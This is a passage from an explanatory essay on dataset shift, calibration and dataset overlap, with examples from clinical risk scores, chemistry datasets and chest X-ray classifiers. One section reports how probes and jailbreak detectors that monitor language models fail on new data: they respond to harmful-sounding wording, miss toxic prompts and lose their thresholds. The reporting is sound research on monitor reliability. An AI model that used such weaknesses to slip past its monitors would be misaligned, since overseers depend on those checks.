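| Netherlands | 0.76 | 27% | 13% | 0.82 | 49% |
| Finland | 0.78 | 24% | 12% | 0.94 | 61% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 0.79 | 19% | 8% | 0.92 | 38% |
| Brazil | 0.80 | 15% | 13% | 1.01 | 14% |
| Nepal | 0.75 | 13% | 12% | 1.05 | 11% |
| Uruguay | 0.79 | 19% | 21% | 0.84 | 22% |
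| India | 0.66 | 14% | 15% | 0.55 | 20% |

In Finland the score ranked patients almost as well as in Brazil, but it predicted twice as many deaths as occurred. Prior shift can't be the main reason, because death rates in the Netherlands, Finland, Brazil and Nepal were all between 12% and 13%, while the average predictions ranged from 13% to 27%.

A more likely reason is that the same inputs indicate different levels of risk in different places. The three registries with the largest overestimates also had the most patients on blood-pressure drugs. The score counts these drugs as a sign of danger, but they are a weaker sign where doctors use them readily. These registries also had the most patients recovering from planned surgery (26% to 38%, against 15% to 20% elsewhere), whom the score's earlier studies had left out. Seven registries are too few to separate the two explanations.

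In India, the score underestimated risk for low-risk patients and overestimated it for high-risk patients. Most of these errors cancelled in the average, so the average alone is not enough to judge the predictions. The average prediction was less than 2 percentage points too low, but the slope was 0.55 and the intercept −0.58. On the fitted line, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of 14%, and a predicted 50% to an actual 36%.

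Classifiers can also strongly underestimate risk. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes a model that predicts which patients will stay in hospital unusually long after aortic surgery. At a second hospital, it still ranked patients very well, and its calibration slope of 0.86 was not significantly different from 1. But the calibration intercept was 1.63, so the actual odds of a long stay were about five times the predicted odds. Patients there stayed longer on average, perhaps because of different discharge policies. If that is the cause, the same patient could get a different label in each hospital, which is concept shift.

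*Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* offers some evidence that a model's ranking transfers better than its average prediction. When each hospital in turn served as the target, the AUC and the slope varied between hospitals no more than expected by chance, while the average error varied considerably. However, most of that variation came from one small hospital.

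### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sometimes the ranking fails as well. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63 and its calibration was poor.

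The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so about 6,100 were false alarms, and the model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases. Most of the errors were false alarms, but a different threshold would not solve the problem. Raising it would have reduced the false alarms but increased the misses, and the model was already missing two thirds of sepsis cases.

Different sepsis labels may explain part of the gap between these results and Epic's own. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher says Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the Michigan team considered imprecise.

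The model also ranked patients weakly outside Michigan. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model covering 11 sets of results. The pooled AUC was 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The review pooled only AUCs, so it can't show whether the predicted risks were generally too high or too low.

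Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 in one system to 37 in another. A shared threshold of 35 would have missed a much larger share of cases in the first system than in the second.

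Under pure prior shift, the same threshold would catch 60% of cases in every health system, because that share depends only on the scores of patients who have sepsis. The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, which suggests that the cases themselves differ. But each system had tuned the model on its own past patients, which may explain some of the variation.

### A probe for harmful requests

Classifiers that monitor language models show the same one-sided errors. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on four language models to detect harmful requests. The source dataset was XSTest, whose 450 prompts include safe and unsafe requests that use the same alarming words, such as questions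 about killing a computer process and killing a person.

Tsatsos then tested the probes on OR-Bench, which other researchers had written by a different method, using 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are benign and 655 that are toxic. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts (roughly 380 to 550 false alarms per probe) and missed 19% to 41% of the toxic ones (roughly 120 to 270 misses). The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so the false alarms were concentrated on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

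The probes' AUC was between 0.88 and 0.93 on unfamiliar types of XSTest prompt, but between 0.67 and 0.84 on OR-Bench. AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so the drop came from the learned feature. A classifier that used only the text of the prompts reached an AUC of 0.64 on OR-Bench. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm.

The threshold also transferred badly. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, so the same probes now erred mostly by missing harmful requests. Some of this drop may be due to overfitting, because probes tend to give their training prompts more extreme scores than new ones. A threshold set on training prompts would then be too strict for new prompts from any dataset.

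*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) has a clearer example of a bad threshold. The researchers studied detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a language model's safety training. They set each threshold to give 5% false alarms on a curated collection of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, a linear probe on Llama-2 gave about 20% false alarms. Prior shift can't explain the increase, because the false-alarm rate counts only harmless prompts. Real users' harmless prompts received higher scores than the curated ones, and setting the threshold on such prompts controlled false alarms better.

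Probes can pick up misleading features when an item's dataset predicts its label. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes for malicious prompts on 18 datasets, six entirely malicious and five entirely benign. A probe can do well on such data by recognising the dataset, much as a pneumonia model recognised the hospital an X-ray came from. For one language model, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test datasets were left out of training. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features depended on particular datasets being in the training data.

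A misleading feature can also cause severe errors that are not one-sided. *How High Is 0.6? (2026)* reports results for classifiers trained to tell true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then tested on statements about which is smaller. A classifier that used only the wording got every answer wrong, and a published probe on a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model was right only 7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If half the statements are true, a classifier that gets every answer wrong makes as many false alarms as misses, so its mean signed error is zero.

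## How can the overlap between two datasets be measured, and does it predict transfer?

Comparing the inputs of two datasets might show whether a model's errors will be large, but it cannot show the direction of those errors. Measuring how far the inputs overlap requires no target labels, so anyone can do it before using a model on new data.

### Shared items and nearest neighbours

The simplest measure is the number of items that appear in both datasets, which depends on the rule for deciding when two items are the same. When Glavatskikh and colleagues built PC9, they merged entries whose InChI codes were identical or differed only in the part that distinguishes mirror-image forms, which removed about 19,000 of 118,662 entries. Under the same rule, the molecules shared with QM9 make up 18% of PC9 and 14% of QM9, although Busk and colleagues counted 18% more shared molecules. In some matched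 pairs, the geometries differ enough that their nuclear repulsion energies differ by more than 10,000 kcal/mol.

Counting shared items misses items that are similar but not identical. By this measure, datasets A and B in the running example don't overlap at all.

The distance from each target item to the nearest source item takes similarity into account. In the running example, an item of B at x = 0.8 is very close to an item of A, while an item of B at x = 1.6 is 0.6 away from the nearest item of A. The average distance is 0.33 from B's items to A but only 0.125 from A's items to B, because a smaller share of A lies outside B's range, and that share does not extend as far.

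For images, researchers usually measure the distance between embeddings from a trained network. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) does this for six ImageNet-type test sets. For each test image, it finds the nearest neighbour in ImageNet's training set and in LAION, a much larger web collection, and records which of the two is closer.

The measured overlap depends on the embedding, because one that ignores brightness puts a dark and a bright photograph of the same street close together. Nearest-neighbour distance also ignores how many source examples are nearby, so a single stray one makes the distance small in a region where the model has learned almost nothing.

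### Placing one dataset on the other's map

A two-dimensional map shows where each dataset has many items and where it has few. One kind, the self-organising map, is a grid of nodes that each represent a typical molecule. Each molecule goes to the node it most resembles, and training arranges the grid so that neighbouring nodes represent similar molecules. Glavatskikh and colleagues built one of these maps from QM9 and another from PC9, then placed each dataset's molecules on the other's map.

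PC9's molecules spread evenly over QM9's map, while QM9's molecules left many nodes of PC9's map empty. The even spread doesn't mean that QM9 covers PC9's chemistry, because this kind of map assigns every molecule to its nearest node, however poor the match.

To measure the quality of the match, Glavatskikh and colleagues defined an affinity score for placing dataset B on a map built from dataset A:

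S = Σ p_B,i × exp( −|p_A,i − p_B,i| − |d_A,i − d_B,i| / r_A,i )

The sum runs over the nodes i. Here p is the share of a dataset's molecules in the node, d is the average distance of those molecules within the node, and r is the range of these distances for A. A score of 1 means a perfect match. The score has a density part, which compares the shares, and a distance part:

| | Affinity | Density part | Distance part |
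|---|---|---|---|
| PC9 on QM9's map | 0.85 | 0.997 | 0.85 |
| QM9 on PC9's map | 0.94 | 0.999 | 0.94 |

The density part is close to 1 mainly because the maps have so many nodes. If two datasets filled opposite halves of a 2,500-node map, their shares would differ by only 1/1,250 at each node, and the density part would still be exp(−0.0008), or 0.999. The density part therefore can't detect even a complete lack of overlap, and the distance part determines almost the whole score.

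The two affinity scores differ because overlap is directional. Most of the local bonding in QM9 also occurs in PC9, so QM9's molecules closely match their nodes. PC9's peroxides and other unfamiliar molecules share nodes with ordinary QM9 molecules that they don't closely resemble. The direction agrees with the transfer tests, but this is only one pair of datasets.

### Why overlap becomes rarer with more inputs

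The density ratio compares how common an input is in the two datasets:

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

In the running example, with A as the source, w is 0 below x = 0.5, 2/3 in the overlap and infinite above 1. The ratio fully describes how the input distributions differ, but it is hard to estimate when each item has many inputs.

Many statistical guarantees require the ratio to stay within fixed limits. Mix equal numbers of source and target items, and let e(x) be the probability that an item with input x came from the target, so that w = e / (1 − e). Strict overlap means that for some fixed η above zero,

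η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η for every x

With η = 0.1, no kind of item can be more than nine times as common in one dataset as in the other. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows how demanding this requirement is. The paper compares treated and untreated people, but the same mathematics applies to source and target datasets.

Small differences across many features can make two datasets easy to tell apart. Suppose each item has 100 independent yes/no features, and each feature is a "yes" for 55% of target items and 45% of source items. A guess at an item's dataset based on one feature is right 55% of the time. Counting the yeses across all 100 features raises this to about 84%, and across 1,000 such features to 99.9%. An item with a "yes" for all 100 features is (0.55/0.45)¹⁰⁰, or about 500 million, times as common in the target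 as in the source.

D'Amour and colleagues proved a general limit. For p uncorrelated inputs with standard deviation 1, strict overlap requires

average difference between the two datasets' means ≤ √( [1/(η(1 − η)) − 4] / p )

With η = 0.1, the average difference can be at most 0.27 standard deviations for 100 inputs, 0.08 for 1,000 and 0.03 for 10,000. Two datasets from different makers will rarely match that closely. The limit is looser when the inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, because each adds less new information.

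An advantage of using more inputs is that items with the same inputs are more likely to have the same label. If the inputs omit the number of unpaired electrons, PC9's triplets look like ordinary molecules with the wrong energies. Adding that number would place them clearly outside QM9's support.

Two datasets can still appear to overlap well on a two-dimensional map. Each point on the map combines many different inputs, and the density ratio there is the average of w over the source items at that point, so extreme values tend to disappear. If a map showed only two of the 100 features above, each of the four possible combinations would contain 20% to 30% of each dataset. Overlap on a map is therefore weak evidence of overlap in the full feature space, and a gap can be visible on one map but not another, as with the alloys added to the Materials Project by 2021.

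However, D'Amour and colleagues showed that overlap in a summary of the inputs is enough if the summary contains everything that affects which dataset an item belongs to. For example, if two collectors differed only in the size of molecule they preferred, comparing sizes would be enough. Usually, though, nobody knows the selection rule well enough to choose such a summary.

### Training a classifier to tell datasets apart

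Instead of estimating the density ratio directly, we can label every item with the dataset it came from and train a classifier to predict that label. Its accuracy on held-out items measures how different the inputs are. *Investigating Generalization in Neural Networks under Optimally Evolved Training Perturbations* (2020) gives the usual formula for turning the classifier's error rate ε into a distance:

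distance = 2(1 − 2ε)

For two datasets of equal size, this distance is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. It approximates the divergence d in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. For A and B, the best possible classifier is right 5/6 of the time, so the distance is 4/3. Half of that is 2/3, the same value as in the earlier calculation.

The accuracy of a classifier that tells two datasets apart also puts an upper bound on their overlap. A result from D'Amour and colleagues implies that if the classifier separates two equally large datasets with 99% accuracy, at most 10% of all items lie in regions where neither dataset is more than nine times as common as the other.

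Lower accuracies are harder to interpret. The best classifier can tell items in A from items in B 83% of the time, when two thirds of B lies outside A. It would be just as accurate on two datasets whose supports overlap completely, if they contained the same two kinds of item in proportions of 83 to 17 and 17 to 83. Accuracy also stays the same when the datasets are swapped, so it can't show which one covers more of the other.

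Torralba and Efros introduced this test to computer vision in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 collections, and it identified the source of new images 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Accuracy was still rising as they added training data. Because the collections had different aims, Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cropped images of cars from five of them. The classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

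*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the game with much larger and more varied collections. The main test used YFCC, which contains photographs from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which contain images from across the web. A neural network trained on a million images from each identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, while 20 machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4% and guessing would give 33.3%. Accuracy was above 80% for 16 of the 20 possible groups of three drawn from six collections.

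The network was not just memorising images. When Liu and He split one collection at random into three fake "datasets", accuracy on new images fell to chance. They also added noise, blurred the images or reduced their resolution to try to remove technical traces such as compression artefacts. Accuracy stayed between 68% and 81%, so they concluded that the network used more than these traces.

### Content or image resolution?

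Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute that conclusion. The collections contain images of different sizes, and resizing an image for a network leaves faint traces of its original resolution. A network with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4% in Liu and He's test, far above the human average, which suggested to them that the task requires little understanding of content.

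Three networks were trained to identify which dataset real images came from, then tested on computer-generated textures with no content. At 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a common size in CC, they assigned 49% to 57% of them to CC. In another test, shrinking every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it lowered accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%.

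One study measured differences in content with DINOv2, a network trained without labels to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same image. The study sorted the embeddings into three clusters without using the dataset labels, then matched each cluster to a dataset in the way that gave the highest accuracy. That accuracy was 47%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The same method reached 82% on the object classes of CIFAR-10.

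The textures show that networks respond to resolution when they have nothing else to use, but not how much they rely on it for real photographs. Shrinking an image removes real detail along with the traces of resizing, but on shrunken images the networks were still right about twice as often as chance would predict.

The clustering result is weaker evidence than it looks, because clustering groups images by their largest differences, regardless of which dataset they come from. Suppose two datasets have the same mix of indoor and outdoor scenes, but one contains only old furniture and cars and the other only new ones. Two clusters would probably separate indoor from outdoor scenes and match the datasets only half the time, even though the age of the objects identifies the dataset of every image. Saleknia and Sabokrou also trained a linear classifier on the same embeddings with the dataset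 labels, and it reached 67% accuracy, so the embeddings contained information about the datasets that clustering had missed.

They reply that a classifier trained with labels may use traces of resolution even in these embeddings. To show this, they compared DataComp images with copies enlarged by an AI model, which have the same content. The linear classifier told them apart 77% of the time, while clustering did no better than chance. This is a fair objection to the 67% figure, but it also confirms that clustering can miss a difference that a simple classifier detects easily. A clustering result close to chance therefore does not show that the datasets have the same content.

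Better evidence on content comes from Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, who replaced the images with descriptions of what they show. These are accuracies for the same three collections:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Images rebuilt by a network that removes some fine traces | 77.4% |
| Maps of which object or surface covers each pixel | 69.8% |
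| Long written captions | 66.1% |
| Short written captions | 63.8% |
| Boxes with the names of the objects | 61.9% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |

A caption has no pixels, so it cannot contain traces of resizing. The captioning model might describe small or blurred images differently, but that is unlikely to explain accuracy almost twice that of chance. Average colour alone also predicted the source slightly more accurately than clustering did.

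Content alone therefore probably identifies the source of about two thirds of the images, and technical traces account for much of the remaining accuracy. Saleknia and Sabokrou are right that 84.7% overstates the difference in content, but their 47% understates it. They also found that the images clustering assigned correctly had common themes, with mostly people and indoor scenes in CC, products and graphics in DataComp, and outdoor scenes in YFCC.

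### Does less overlap mean a larger loss of accuracy?

Large distances often go with large losses, but the relation is loose. *Domain Divergences* (2020) compares 12 measures on three language tasks. Its authors trained a model on one collection of text, tested it on the others and calculated how well each measure correlated with the loss of accuracy. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Parts of speech | Names in text | Sentiment of reviews |
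|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset classifier | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Difference in word frequencies (Rényi divergence) | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Shared vocabulary | −0.44 | −0.46 | −0.57 |
| Angle between embeddings (cosine) | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

The correlations for shared vocabulary are negative because more overlap goes with a smaller loss. No measure was best on every task. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the losses, so the dataset classifier left most of it unexplained. Many texts also resembled another collection more than their own, which an average distance between whole collections does not show.

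Part of the problem is that some targets are harder for every model, as PC9 was. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) therefore compares two definitions of the loss. Both subtract the model's score on the target, the first from its score on its own dataset and the second from the score of a model trained on the target. Distance predicted the second loss better, as we would expect if the first also reflects the target's difficulty.

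Distance between datasets predicts transfer best when they differ in a single controlled way. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports tests on CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur and other damage. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the damage moved the average features of each class further from their original values. The photographs and their labels stayed the same, so the distance measured little except the severity of the damage.

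Liu and He's collections also show a rough link between overlap and transfer. DataComp and LAION are hard to tell apart. Their classifier scored below 80% only on the four groups of three collections that include both. Networks trained on one of the two also transferred well to the other, as measured by loss on a task without human labels, in which a network learns to match two altered versions of the same image. A network trained on LAION had a loss of 1.787 on DataComp, against 1.772 for one trained on DataComp itself. But transfer can differ by direction, which a single accuracy figure for a pair of collections cannot predict. A network trained on YFCC had a loss 0.90 higher on DataComp than DataComp's own network, while a network trained on DataComp had a loss 0.46 higher on YFCC than YFCC's own network.

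In other tests the link disappears or reverses. *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (2026) studies models that detect power-grid faults from the measurements of one protective relay. The paper tested each model on other relays, giving 56 ordered pairs of source and target, and measured the distance between each pair in the model's internal features. The correlation between distance and the rate of missed faults was 0.35, but only 0.05 when calculated from ranks. For false alarms the correlation was −0.38, so greater distances went with fewer false alarms. These figures are imprecise because the pairs share models and relays and come from a single training run.

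*Detecting the Machine* (2026) found the same reversal with detectors of AI-written text. The paper predicted that texts from more distant language models would be harder to detect, but all three of its distance measures correlated negatively with the loss of AUC.

### Why visible and harmful differences come apart

Overlap matters only for the inputs that affect the label or that the model uses. Suppose we add to the running example a second input, z, that has no effect on y. If z lies between 0 and 1 in the source and between 2 and 3 in the target, a dataset classifier is always right. But if x has the same distribution in both datasets, a model that uses only x is as accurate on the target as on the source.

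ImageNet and its copy, ImageNet-V2, are real datasets that a classifier can tell apart, but the difference between them has limited effects. Liu and He's classifier did so 81.8% of the time after training on only 8,000 images from each. That is close to the 83% for A and B, where the error can rise from zero to two thirds, but accuracy on ImageNet-V2 fell by at most 14 points. A brain-scan study discussed later also found that its datasets were easy to identify, but that this did not cause the models' failure.

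Two shifts of the same distance can affect a classifier differently, because its answers change only for items that cross its decision boundary. The power-grid study gives this as a reason why distance predicted errors so poorly. It also notes that a model that wrongly flags most of the target as faults may map those items to a small region of its internal features, which reduces the measured distance even though the errors are large.

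Harmful differences can also be hard to detect. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) includes tests on CIFAR-10 images altered very slightly to fool a classifier. With 1,000 images, two tests that compared individual features never detected the change, and a test of the whole distribution detected it 7% of the time.

A measure that takes account of the model can predict transfer better. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for models that make predictions from tables of data. The method briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on some labelled source items while reversing its earlier predictions on a batch of unlabelled target items. If the batch resembles the source, these aims conflict and the error on the source items stays high. If the batch lies where the model's predictions are uncertain, retraining can achieve both aims, so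 a low error on the source items warns that the model may transfer poorly to that batch.

On 14 datasets, this method matched or beat 15 others at detecting harmful shifts, and it raised far fewer false alarms on harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues' proof that it works covers only extreme shifts, and the proof's main condition did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where they checked it. The method also can't detect a label offset, because it uses only the target's inputs.

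## Does training on several datasets together remove the error?

Pooled training fits one model to several merged datasets. Whether this removes a one-sided error depends on the cause. If the predictions are too low because the source dataset lacks part of the space, examples from the target dataset fill the gap. But if the cause is that the same items have higher labels in the target dataset, the merged data contain two different labels for the same input, and a model that receives only the input cannot predict both.

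### Filling a gap

In the running example, the line fitted to dataset A was far too low on dataset B. Fitting a line to equal numbers of examples from both, with the same labelling, gives

ŷ = 1.96x − 0.68

| Trained on | Mean signed error on A | Mean signed error on B | MAE on A | MAE on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.67 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| A and B | −0.03 | +0.03 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The systematic error on B has almost disappeared, but the MAE on A has nearly quadrupled, because one straight line cannot fit the curve from 0 to 2. A model that could fit curves would match x² everywhere and have no error on either dataset. Pooling fills a gap without increasing the error elsewhere only if the model is flexible enough to fit the larger region.

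Adding data from the missing region also helps in real datasets, where 50 such alloys improved the random forest described earlier. But later training can undo part of the benefit. For example, fine-tuning interatomic potentials on relaxations alone brought back some of the softening that broader training data had removed.

### Averaging two sets of labels

Now raise B's labels by 0.2 again and replace the line with a model that can fit any curve. Least squares makes this model predict the average of the labels at each x. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of examples and p_A(x) and p_B(x) the densities of the inputs. B's share of the examples at x is

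r(x) = n_B p_B(x) / [ n_A p_A(x) + n_B p_B(x) ]

If f_A(x) and f_B(x) are the two datasets' labels, the pooled model predicts

ŷ(x) = [1 − r(x)] f_A(x) + r(x) f_B(x)

Writing δ(x) for the offset f_B(x) − f_A(x), the signed errors are

error on A = r(x) δ(x)

error on B = −[1 − r(x)] δ(x)

In the overlap, A has a density of 1 and B has a density of 2/3. With equal numbers of examples from each dataset, B's share of the examples there is r = (2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.4. Training on both datasets gives errors of +0.08 on A and −0.12 on B in the overlap, whereas a flexible model trained on A alone would have errors of 0 on A and −0.2 on B.

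The two errors always differ by δ, regardless of the amount of data. Changing the proportions of A and B only moves error from one dataset to the other. With ten times as many examples from B as from A, the errors in the overlap become +0.17 on A and −0.03 on B.

Averaging also creates jumps that neither dataset has. Only A has examples below x = 0.5 and only B has examples above x = 1, so the pooled predictions jump by 0.08 at x = 0.5 and by another 0.12 at x = 1. A neural network would smooth each jump into a steep slope. If x were the position of an atom and y its energy, that slope would be a large force that appears in neither set of calculations.

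A model trained to minimise the absolute error predicts the median label instead. In the overlap, 60% of the examples come from A, so the model would reproduce A's labels exactly and be 0.2 too low on B. Vazquez-Salazar and colleagues trained their networks with an absolute error, so this is a realistic choice in chemistry.

### Why the pooled errors look balanced

As explained earlier, minimising the squared error removes any lean on the training data as a whole. This holds whenever the model includes a constant that training can set freely, as nearly all models do. If m_A and m_B are the mean signed errors on the two datasets' training examples, then

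n_A m_A + n_B m_B = 0

The mean errors, weighted by dataset size, must therefore cancel, whatever the labels are. In the example, half of A and a third of B lie in the overlap, so m_A is +0.04 and m_B is −0.04. If B has ten times as many examples as A, they are +0.087 and −0.0087. The mean error is then ten times larger in magnitude on the smaller dataset, but the overall mean is still zero. A random test split of the pooled data will also have a mean error near zero, because it has the same mix of sources.

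The histogram of the errors can look just as reassuring. If the two datasets had the same inputs and the same number of items, every prediction would be 0.1 too high for A and 0.1 too low for B. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or more would merge the two peaks into a single symmetric hump around zero, like the histogram of a model with no systematic error. Plotting the errors separately for each source would show one hump centred at +0.1 and another at −0.1.

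A symmetric histogram of pooled errors is not evidence that a model will transfer to a new dataset, because training guarantees a mean error of zero only on the datasets in the pool.

Classifiers trained with the usual log loss follow the same rule. Their predicted probabilities add up to the number of positives in the pooled training data, so a model can overestimate risk at one hospital, underestimate it at another and still look well calibrated overall.

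### QM9 and PC9 in one training set

Nobody appears to have trained a model on QM9 and PC9 together and published its errors on each dataset separately. Glavatskikh et al., Busk et al. and Vazquez-Salazar et al. all trained on one dataset at a time.

The formulas above give a rough prediction of the error after joint training. A molecule in both datasets would appear with two labels, typically about 20 kcal/mol apart, and a model that could not distinguish the two entries would predict the midpoint. Its predictions would be about 10 kcal/mol too high for QM9 and 10 too low for PC9. These errors average to zero, but each is about ten times what chemists accept.

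The real result might look better. The two datasets' molecular shapes also come from calculations with different basis sets, so bond lengths may differ slightly but consistently. A sensitive network could use these differences to identify a molecule's dataset and reproduce that dataset's label. This has not been tested for molecules, but something similar has happened with X-rays.

### When the input reveals the source

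Give every item in the running example a second input, z, which is 0 throughout A and 1 throughout B. It could be a mark in the corner of an image. The pooled model can now learn

ŷ = x² + 0.2z

and fit both datasets perfectly, with no compromise between the labels. On a third dataset, though, the prediction depends on whatever z happens to be there, which may have nothing to do with how that dataset's makers assigned labels.

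Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a real case. They trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both. They tested the networks on new X-rays from those two sources and on 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. These are the AUCs:

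| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the pooled model ranked patients about as well as the model trained on that hospital alone. The large apparent gain in its score, to 0.931, came from comparing patients across hospitals.

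Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2%) than at NIH (1.2%). Calling every Mount Sinai X-ray pneumonia and every NIH X-ray healthy would be right for about 92% of the pneumonia cases and 80% of the others. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the images and ranked X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. Its AUC on the mixed test set was 0.861.

The difference in rates came partly from labelling. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. Mount Sinai's patients were probably also sicker, since most of its X-rays came from portable scanners used for people too unstable to move.

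A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. It used the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray, but the markers were not necessary. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

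To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but they divided the cases differently:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, mixed test set | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
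| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the pneumonia rates were equal, the score on the mixed test set predicted the score in Indiana well. The more the rates differed, the better the model did on the mixed test set, but the improvement never carried over to Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise, and it is less certain that unequal rates made the models worse there.

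In the main experiment, the pooled model had the highest AUC in Indiana. Its confidence interval overlaps those of the other two models, but there is no sign that pooling did harm. The pooled test was misleading, because it gave an AUC of 0.931 when 0.815 was closer to the truth for a new hospital.

Even one hospital's data can behave like a pooled dataset. A network identified, without a single mistake, whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had pneumonia rates of 41% and 33%, so a model could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Fomin's probes for malicious prompts, described earlier, learned similar shortcuts in 2026 from 18 pooled text datasets.

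### Adding a second hospital

Adding a hospital to the training data can also lower accuracy on the hospitals included in that data. In *When More is Less* (2023), Compton, Zhang and colleagues used four public collections of chest X-rays with 100,000 to 243,000 images each. They trained one network to detect a condition using a single collection, trained another after adding a second collection, and tested both networks on both collections. They divided the test images into four groups, those with and without the condition from each hospital, and recorded each network's accuracy on the group where it was least accurate.

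Adding the second collection lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 combinations of collections and conditions (43%), even though half of the test images came from the same source as the added images. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of training images fixed, the share rose to 51%, so some of the benefit in the other cases came from having more images.

The proposed explanation is the link between hospital and disease. If a disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, a model that partly relies on recognising the hospital will do better on A's sick patients and B's healthy ones, and worse on A's healthy patients and B's sick ones. This happened in 37 of the 47 cases. The networks' internal features also contained information about the hospital. A simple classifier could use them to identify it almost perfectly, even for hospitals the networks had not been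 trained on.

Some of the drop may occur simply because adding a collection where a disease is rarer makes a network predict that disease less often. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 0.16, which suggests that the networks rarely predicted pneumonia at all, and results tended to be worse when the added collection had a lower disease rate. A lower decision threshold might recover part of that loss, but the study did not test this.

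Compton and colleagues tried to break the link by discarding healthy images from the collection with the lower disease rate until the rates matched. In the 47 cases where adding data had worsened the result, balancing improved it in 45, but the balanced pair beat the original single collection in only 33. In the 61 cases where adding data had helped, balancing worsened the result in 26, probably because it discarded useful images.

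### How much is someone else's data worth?

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) looked for a way to choose which hospitals' data to add. They predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 US hospitals, using 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients from each. Adding hospital 443's data to a logistic regression raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

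They then ranked the hospitals by similarity, using the output of a classifier trained to tell two hospitals' patients apart. These are the results for hospital 199:

| Training data | AUC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 only | 0.842 |
| With the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| With a mixture of all the hospitals | 0.842 |
| With the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

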